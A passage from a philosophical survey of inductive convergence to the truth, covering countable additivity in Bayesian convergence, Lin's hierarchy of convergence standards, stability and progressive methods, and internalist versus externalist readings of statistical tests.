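Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Bayesians can have this doubt if they give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Without it, probabilities have to add up this way only for finitely many events, so an agent could give every whole number probability 0 and still be certain that one of them will come up. Such an agent can also give a positive probability to never converging. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) quotes an earlier warning by Cory Juhl and Kevin Kelly that countable additivity is "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" rather than a mere technical convenience.

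Countable additivity also gives agents something close to a uniform guarantee, judged by their own probabilities. The agent who gives biases of 0.6 and 0.4 probability one half each can calculate that, after about 250 tosses, there is a 99% chance that the posterior probability of the true hypothesis will exceed 99% and stay above it forever. Almost-uniform convergence requires such a sample size for every level of accuracy, with all failures confined to a single event whose small probability we fix in advance. With countable additivity, this follows from almost sure convergence. We can choose sample sizes that allow a 0.5% chance of failure at the first level, 0.25% at the next and so on, so the chance of any failure is at most 1%. With only finite additivity, the chance of any failure can exceed the sum of the individual chances.

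In 2021 Michael Nielsen published a theorem stating that two weaker conditions are together equivalent to almost-uniform convergence. The first is that events decided by finitely many observations can approximate every event. The second is countable additivity only for the time at which a posterior first passes a given threshold. Khan and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary but, even together, not sufficient. In their counterexample, the posteriors almost surely converge to the truth, but no single event of small probability covers the failures at every accuracy. They also prove that the posteriors do converge almost uniformly for some merely finitely additive priors, so someone who gives up countable additivity can share Elga's doubt but doesn't have to.

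Even an almost-uniform guarantee holds only if the prior does not rule out the truth. If the coin in the example is fair, after 250 tosses the agent is over 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses about half the time.

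## Does a guarantee about the limit justify using a method now?

If we change the n^(−1/4) rule for testing whether a coin is fair so that it returns "unfair" for the first million tosses, whatever the data, the new rule is still Chernoff-consistent, because both error probabilities have the same limits as before. The same is true if we replace a million with a trillion. So for any finite data set and any answer to the question, some consistent method gives that answer.

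Rudolf Carnap raised this objection in 1945 against Hans Reichenbach, who had justified induction by its convergence in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* credits Salmon (1991) with a similar complaint, that convergence to the truth is compatible with any crazy behaviour in the short run.

Stronger kinds of convergence don't remove the problem. A method that almost surely settles on the truth, or that converges at the fastest possible rate, can still begin with a million absurd answers. So can a method that converges uniformly, because the single sample size that is enough for every possible world may be larger than a million.

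In statisticians' version of the objection, consistency is too weak to help anyone choose between tests. Suppose measurements are symmetrically distributed around an unknown centre, and we want to know whether the centre is 0 or higher. The t-test uses the sample mean, and the sign test only counts how many measurements are positive. Like practically any reasonable test, both have a low asymptotic significance level and power tending to 1 against every fixed alternative. To compare them, statisticians look at alternatives that approach 0 in proportion to 1/√n, where the power tends to a value between the significance level and 1. The sign test then needs about 57% more data than the t-test if the measurements are normal, but only half as much data as the t-test if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Such comparisons help with choosing a test, but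 they don't explain why anyone with a finite sample should care about consistency.

### Peirce's justification of induction

Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who had seen the tide rise just often enough to suspect that it would rise every half-day forever. The Greek tested this by further observation, found that his predictions came true, and provisionally accepted the theory. Peirce thought the only justification for accepting it was that the method, if we keep using it, "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into".

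Lin emphasizes the word "must". Peirce wanted a guarantee that the method reaches the truth in every possibility the inquirer's background assumptions leave open, not just in the actual world. The inquirer can work out this guarantee without knowing which possibility is actual. The justification would be trivial if Peirce had defined truth as whatever science converges to, but Lin cites textual evidence that Peirce was a realist about truth.

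### Three standards and three questions

In *Unified Inductive Logic*, Lin arranges three standards of convergence from high to low.

- *Surely exact*: in every possible world, there is a sample size from which the method always gives exactly the true answer.
- *Probably exact*: in every possible world, the probability of giving exactly the true answer tends to 1. For a test this is Chernoff-consistency, and for choosing among models it is model selection consistency.
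- *Probably close*: in every possible world, the probability that the answer lies within any given distance of the truth tends to 1. For an estimator this is estimation consistency.

Three simple questions differ in the highest standard that any method can meet.

| Question | Surely exact | Probably exact | Probably close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all ravens black? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the coin fair? | no | yes | yes |
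| What is the coin's bias? | no | no | yes |

To find out whether all ravens are black, we observe one bird after another, assuming that we would eventually see a nonblack raven if there were one. We answer "yes" until a nonblack raven appears and "no" from then on. Our answer is right from the start if all ravens are black, and otherwise from the first counterexample on. This method is therefore sure to settle on the truth, though we may never be sure that it has done so.

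No method can meet this standard when testing whether a coin is fair. A fair coin and an unfair one can produce the same infinite sequence of tosses, so a method that settles on either answer for that sequence is wrong about one of the coins. The n^(−1/4) rule meets the next standard.

No method can meet even that standard for the coin's bias. We can number all the finite records of heads and tails 1, 2, 3 and so on. A method gives at most one answer to each record, so we can number all its possible answers too. But we cannot number all the biases between 0 and 1, so every method leaves some of them out. If the true bias is one of those, the method has probability 0 of being exactly right at every sample size. The observed frequency of heads does meet the lowest standard, by the law of large numbers.

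The raven problem is stated without probabilities, so its row in the table needs a further argument. The set of infinite observation sequences on which the method has settled on the truth by the nth raven grows with n, and every possible sequence eventually belongs to it. If the ravens' colours are partly a matter of chance, countable additivity implies that the probability of this set tends to 1. A method that converges to the truth on every possible sequence therefore also converges to it in probability.

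### Striving for the highest achievable

Lin's principle is that a method is justified only if it meets the highest standard achievable for its problem. Because that standard varies between problems, the principle would explain why we don't criticize an estimator of the coin's bias for never being exactly right, but would criticize a test of fairness that only came close to the truth in some sense.

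Lin (2024), in *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism*, finds the same principle in tests with a fixed sample size. Suppose we toss a coin 100 times to test whether its bias toward heads is at most 0.5. The test that rejects that hypothesis at 59 or more heads has a level of 4.4%, and no other test with that level has more power against any bias above 0.5. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful.

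If the null hypothesis is instead that the coin is exactly fair, no such test exists, because no single test is best against biases of both 0.6 and 0.4. Rejecting at 59 heads or more has a power of about 62% against a bias of 0.6 but only about 0.01% against 0.4, and rejecting at 41 heads or fewer reverses these figures. Statisticians therefore lower the standard and look for the most powerful test among the unbiased ones, which are those whose power is at least the chosen level against every alternative.

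Lin says that the principle gives only a necessary condition for being justified, and that it is incomplete until someone specifies the correct ranking of standards. He calls it a first approximation because two standards may be incomparable, there may be several highest achievable standards or none, and there may be no correct ranking at all.

### Never dropping the truth

Carnap's objection still applies to the three standards because each concerns only what happens eventually. Building on work by Hilary Putnam in 1965, Lin replies by adding a requirement that connects earlier answers with later ones. A method is stable if, in every possible world, once it gives the true answer it never gives any other. Plato suggested in the *Meno* that true opinions are worth more when they stay with us.

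In the raven problem, convergence and stability together rule out counterinduction, which here means answering "no" when every raven so far has been black. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a method answers "no" after k black ravens.
2. If all ravens are black, the method must eventually answer "yes" in order to converge, say after m black ravens, with m greater than k.
3. But the next raven after those m might be nonblack. The true answer would then have been "no" all along, and the method would have given it after k ravens and dropped it after m. So it is not stable.

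Since k can be any number, including 1, the conclusion applies to the first answers. The ordinary inductive method is stable, because it changes its answer only from a false "yes" to a true "no". Uniform convergence would be an even higher standard, but no method can meet it here, because however many black ravens we have seen, the next one may not be black.

The theorem allows a method to go arbitrarily long without giving an answer. Someone who suspends judgement for the first million black ravens and then answers "yes" also converges to the truth and never abandons it once reached. So if we have seen 500 black ravens, the theorem rules out concluding that some raven is nonblack, but it doesn't require us to conclude that all are black.

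Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, adds fast convergence to steady convergence as an aim. In the raven problem, this addition favors the method that answers "yes" from the start over the cautious one, because it reaches the truth earlier if all ravens are black and never later otherwise. Speed alone would not be enough to single out this method, because one that begins with "no" is faster if a nonblack raven turns up before it changes its answer.

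### Progressive methods

A test of whether a coin is fair cannot be guaranteed to keep the true answer once it has given it, because a misleading run of tosses can follow any sample. In his dissertation, *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, Konstantin Genin therefore limits how far the chance of giving the true answer can fall. A method is α-progressive if, in every possible world, enlarging the sample by any amount never lowers that chance by more than α. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the condition only for one additional observation, which would allow many small drops to add up to a large one.

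Common tests have such drops. Suppose we test at the 5% level whether a coin's bias is at most 0.5, and it is actually 0.8. With 5 tosses, the test can reject only if all of them are heads, which has a probability of 33%. With 7 tosses, 6 heads are still not enough, because a fair coin gives at least 6 with probability 6.25%. The test can again reject only if every toss is heads, which now has a probability of 21%, so increasing the sample from 5 to 7 makes the test less likely to correctly reject. With 8 tosses, 7 heads are enough, and the power rises to 50%.

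Progressiveness has a consequence for every sample size. Suppose a test of fairness is Chernoff-consistent and α-progressive.

1. Let p be the probability that it calls a fair coin unfair after n tosses. The probability of each answer changes continuously with the bias, so for coins that are very nearly fair the probability of "unfair" is also about p. For those coins, the answer is true.
2. Since the test is consistent, the probability that it calls a fair coin unfair is practically 0 at some larger sample size m. By continuity, this also holds for coins that are close enough to fair.
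3. For some unfair coins, then, the chance of the true answer falls from about p to about 0 between n and m tosses. Progressiveness allows a fall of at most α, so p is at most α.

The test therefore has level α at every sample size, even though we did not require a level. This excludes the rule that returns "unfair" for the first million tosses.

The same reasoning limits the chance of choosing a quadratic curve when the true one is a straight line, because a quadratic with a tiny x² coefficient produces almost the same data. Genin proves in general, without assuming that the world is simple, that progressive methods must systematically prefer simpler hypotheses, where simpler means more falsifiable. If a method chooses the complex hypothesis too readily, it will have to switch to the simple one as the data accumulate, and in some worlds that means abandoning the truth.

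BIC fails the condition for α = 5%. When a normal mean is so close to 0 that 100 measurements can hardly reveal the difference, BIC correctly chooses the larger model, which allows a nonzero mean, about 13% of the time with 10 measurements and 3% with 100. A heavier penalty in small samples would prevent this drop.

Genin also shows that for typical problems there is an α-progressive method for every α above 0. For a normal mean with a known standard deviation, we can get close to a 5%-progressive method by starting with the one-sided 5% test of a mean of 0 against a higher mean, and letting its cut-off rise without limit, but extremely slowly. This makes the test Chernoff-consistent. A larger sample lowers its power only if the cut-off rises by more than the extra data add to the expected test statistic. This can happen only when the true mean is so close to 0 that the power is still about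 5% or less, so the power cannot fall by much more than 5 percentage points.

However, progressiveness limits only how far a test's chance of being right can fall as the sample grows, not how long it can take to rise. A rule that answers "fair" for the first million tosses and then applies a suitable progressive test is also progressive. If the coin is fair, the rule's chance of being right is 1 for the first million tosses and drops only slightly afterward, and if the coin is unfair, the chance is 0 until the test begins and can only rise from there. Similarly, in the raven problem, stability forbids the wrong conclusion but allows any delay in reaching the right one. To rule out the delay, we need to place a requirement on power at finite sample sizes, for example that the test be unbiased. Convergence then contributes little to the choice of method for a given sample.

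### Convergence as a constraint on priors

When a Bayesian updates by conditionalization, the prior and the data determine every later posterior. Requiring the posterior to converge to the truth in every possible world therefore restricts which priors are acceptable now. Lin reports that statisticians have proposed this constraint, which he credits to Freedman, as a partial answer to the question of where priors should come from. He also notes that the requirement implies a version of Ockham's razor in some curve-fitting problems, by a 1998 result of Diaconis and Freedman.

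In simpler problems, consistency implies very little. Suppose somebody's prior for a coin's bias is as concentrated around 0.9 as if they had seen 9 million heads and 1 million tails. This prior is consistent at every bias, but after a million tosses of a fair coin, half of them heads, the posterior mean is still about 0.86. Carnap's objection applies to this person as much as to the rule that begins with a million fixed answers.

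### Who fixes the ranking?

Requirements added to convergence can differ in which methods they recommend. In Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction, all the emeralds examined so far have been green. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some unknown date are green and the later ones are blue. After each of the first nine green emeralds, an odd method predicts that all the rest will be blue. After the tenth, it switches to "all emeralds are green" and keeps that answer unless a blue one appears. This method converges, and a requirement of stability does not rule it out, because it drops an answer only when a new emerald has shown it to be false and so never drops the truth.

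If we instead ask for as few changes of mind as possible, the odd method fails. It may change its answer as many as ten times, while the natural method, which answers "all green" until a blue emerald appears, changes its answer at most once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that, in problems with such a limit on changes of mind, a method stays within the limit only if it never adopts any hypothesis except the uniquely simplest one that fits the data, and drops it only when the data refute it. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* extends the approach to methods that give their answers with certain probabilities.

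*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) includes this demand in its account of when an agent has inductive reason to believe a proposition. Roughly, believing it must be part of a method that eventually decides the question with as few changes of mind as possible, and within the number the agent tolerates, which may differ between agents. Someone who wants to avoid changes of mind has a reason to prefer this demand to stability, but someone who cares only about not losing the truth does not.

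The theorem about ravens also depends on how late a counterexample can come. Suppose we know that if some raven is nonblack, one will turn up among the first 1,000. A method could then answer "no" until it has seen 1,000 black ravens and "yes" after that. It converges uniformly and never abandons a true answer, even though it can answer counterinductively after each of the first 999 black ravens. So a stronger background assumption makes the question easier and constrains short-run answers less. We would know to trust this method after 1,000 birds, but we still wouldn't know what to believe after 500.

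Some standards conflict. Yang's theorem shows that no method for choosing between two nested models can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal for prediction, although a method can meet either standard alone. The principle then can't guide the choice of method until someone decides whether finding the true model or limiting the worst-case prediction error matters more, which depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

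Even for the usual 5% test, the verdict depends on whether we evaluate a single test or a rule for all sample sizes. For 100 tosses and the null hypothesis that the bias is at most 0.5, the one-sided test is uniformly most powerful, which is the highest standard on Lin's list for a fixed sample. But as a rule for all sample sizes, the 5% test is not Chernoff-consistent, while some other rules are. Since any test for 100 tosses is part of some Chernoff-consistent sequence of tests, this gives someone with 100 tosses no reason to do anything differently.

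Whether a standard is achievable also depends on who or what must achieve it. Leshem argues that computability limits Karl Popper's picture of science as conjecture and refutation. No program can learn certain properties of a mean with only finitely many errors, even if it may revise its answer any number of times. If some uncomputable method could learn one of these properties, it would be odd to call a scientist unjustified for using a computer. Lin allows a version of the principle that counts only standards people have proved to be achievable. This is fairer to the scientist, but a justified method may then become unjustified when somebody proves that another standard is achievable.

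### Why should the best achievable method be good enough?

In their 1933 paper, Neyman and Pearson gave up on judging individual hypotheses and looked instead for rules of behaviour that would not often be wrong in the long run. They wrote that such a rule "tells us nothing" about whether a hypothesis is true in a particular case. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson explain in *Evidence in Classical Statistics* that if we always follow reliable tests, we have evidence that most of our resulting beliefs are true, but not that any particular one is. Fisher called Neyman's philosophy "childish", and Pearson later rejected this extreme position.

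*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) makes the same objection to statistical methods based on confidence levels. It argues that they offer a good policy for deciding when to act as if a hypothesis were true, but don't show that it is rational to believe the hypothesis. This approach "replaces epistemology with policy", as the paper puts it, and so doesn't answer David Hume's question of why the past should inform the future. The argument applies even more strongly to convergence, because a confidence level at least holds at the sample size we have.

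The paper's alternative is the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability as a rational degree of plausibility and so could assign a probability to a single case. But that probability depends on the prior. Coherent beliefs can stay far from the truth for longer than anyone will observe, as they do for the agent with the strong prior for a bias of 0.9. A Bayesian therefore needs some reason beyond coherence to trust the probability.

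One can defend Lin's principle as a claim about means and ends. If we want the true answer to a question, and some methods are sure to find it eventually while others may never find it, we have a reason to avoid the second kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to Kant's hypothetical imperative, which applies only to people who have the relevant aim. A researcher who expects to keep collecting data has an interest in not getting stuck on a false answer. It is much less clear why a method's behaviour at larger sample sizes should matter to someone who must decide today and will get no more data.

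A method can meet the highest achievable standard for a question and still not be good enough to use. No test of whether a coin's bias is rational converges to the truth at every possible bias, so Cover's test, which converges at almost every bias, may meet the highest standard achievable. But someone with a thousand tosses shouldn't rely on its answer. They would do better to suspend judgement or ask a different question, such as whether the bias is within 0.05 of one half.

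This is compatible with Lin's claim, because he offers convergence only as a necessary condition. A method that will go on receiving data is defective if it fails to converge when other methods would. But convergence does not justify an answer drawn from the data we have now. To justify that answer, we need error probabilities at the actual sample size, or a prior that we have reason to accept.

### Internalist and externalist readings

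Epistemologists disagree about whether a person can be justified by facts that they cannot assess from their own point of view. Internalists hold that justification depends only on things such as the person's beliefs, assumptions and reasons. Externalists hold that it can also depend on facts outside the person, typically whether a method is reliable.

Jun Otsuka argues in *Thinking about Statistics* (2023) that frequentist statistics is externalist. If a test is good because its probability of a false rejection is low, and this probability is a physical fact about the world, then the scientist's own perspective seems not to matter. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson compare classical tests with the theory that knowledge requires beliefs that track the truth. They suggest that the tests' reliability may explain why science has done well with them despite their many critics.

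Lin replies that this reading relies on informal definitions. In the formal definition, a level is a bound that holds for every null distribution in the parameter space, and the parameter space represents what the scientist takes for granted. Suppose the null hypothesis is that at least half the marbles in an urn are red. If we assume the urn holds exactly 100 marbles, the possible proportions of red marbles are 0/100, 1/100 and so on up to 100/100. If we assume only that it holds between 10 and 100, more proportions are possible, and the bound has to hold for more of them. A scientist can calculate the level from these assumptions without knowing the actual proportion.

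Suppose instead that we define the level as the probability that the test would reject the null hypothesis if that hypothesis were true, evaluated in the most similar possible world where it is true. The level then depends on the actual mix of marbles in the urn, so nobody could know it without already knowing a good deal about the urn. For example, say we draw 100 marbles with replacement and reject the null if at most 41 are red. If 70% of the marbles are actually red, the null is true, and the level is about two in a billion. If only 30% are red, the most similar world where the null is true has 50% red marbles, and the level is 4.4%.

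The theory of convergence also makes little sense if only the actual world counts. If the coin is fair, the method that always answers "fair" would be perfectly reliable. Every question would have such a method, and pointwise and uniform convergence would be the same. We need a range of possibilities to ask whether a standard is achievable.

Lin points out, however, that this range need not be internalist and could include only the worlds compatible with what the scientist *knows*. Since nobody can know a falsehood, the actual world would always be among them, and whether a guarantee applied would depend partly on facts outside the scientist. He accepts that both kinds of justification have a role and claims only that the internalist reading is natural and fits statistical practice. He seems right about the definitions, but a scientist whose model leaves out a time trend may be fully justified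 by internalist standards in using a 5% test that in fact rejects a true null nearly every time. An externalist can easily explain what went wrong, but an internalist has to find fault with the scientist's assumptions.

### What supports the assumptions?

*The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* sets out the classic argument that no rule of induction can be justified. If we trust induction because it has worked in the past, we are using induction to support itself. If we instead support each rule with a different one, we never finish. A proof of convergence may not avoid these problems. Although the proof is mathematical, it starts from background assumptions that may themselves depend on induction.

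This is more serious for some problems than for others. In the raven problem, the assumptions allow every possible sequence of colours and exclude only the possibility that a nonblack raven exists but is never seen. They do not include the claim that the future will resemble the past, so the proof does not assume what it was supposed to justify. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, addresses a harder version, in which a nonblack raven might never be seen. No method can then converge to the truth in every possible world, because we could see only black ravens forever whether or not all ravens are black.

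The proof for the coin assumes that the tosses are independent and identically distributed. This is an assumption about how future tosses will resemble past ones, and Hume would have asked what supports it. Lin leaves the justification of background assumptions for later work, but suggests following David Annis, who argued in 1978 that what needs justification depends on the context. On this view, an assumption can stand as long as nobody in that context has a real reason to challenge it, which describes scientific practice fairly well. If somebody does have such a reason, the assumption becomes a new question for inquiry, with assumptions of its own. For example, there is a convergent test of whether a sequence is independent and identically distributed, but its proof assumes that the sequence is stationary and ergodic.
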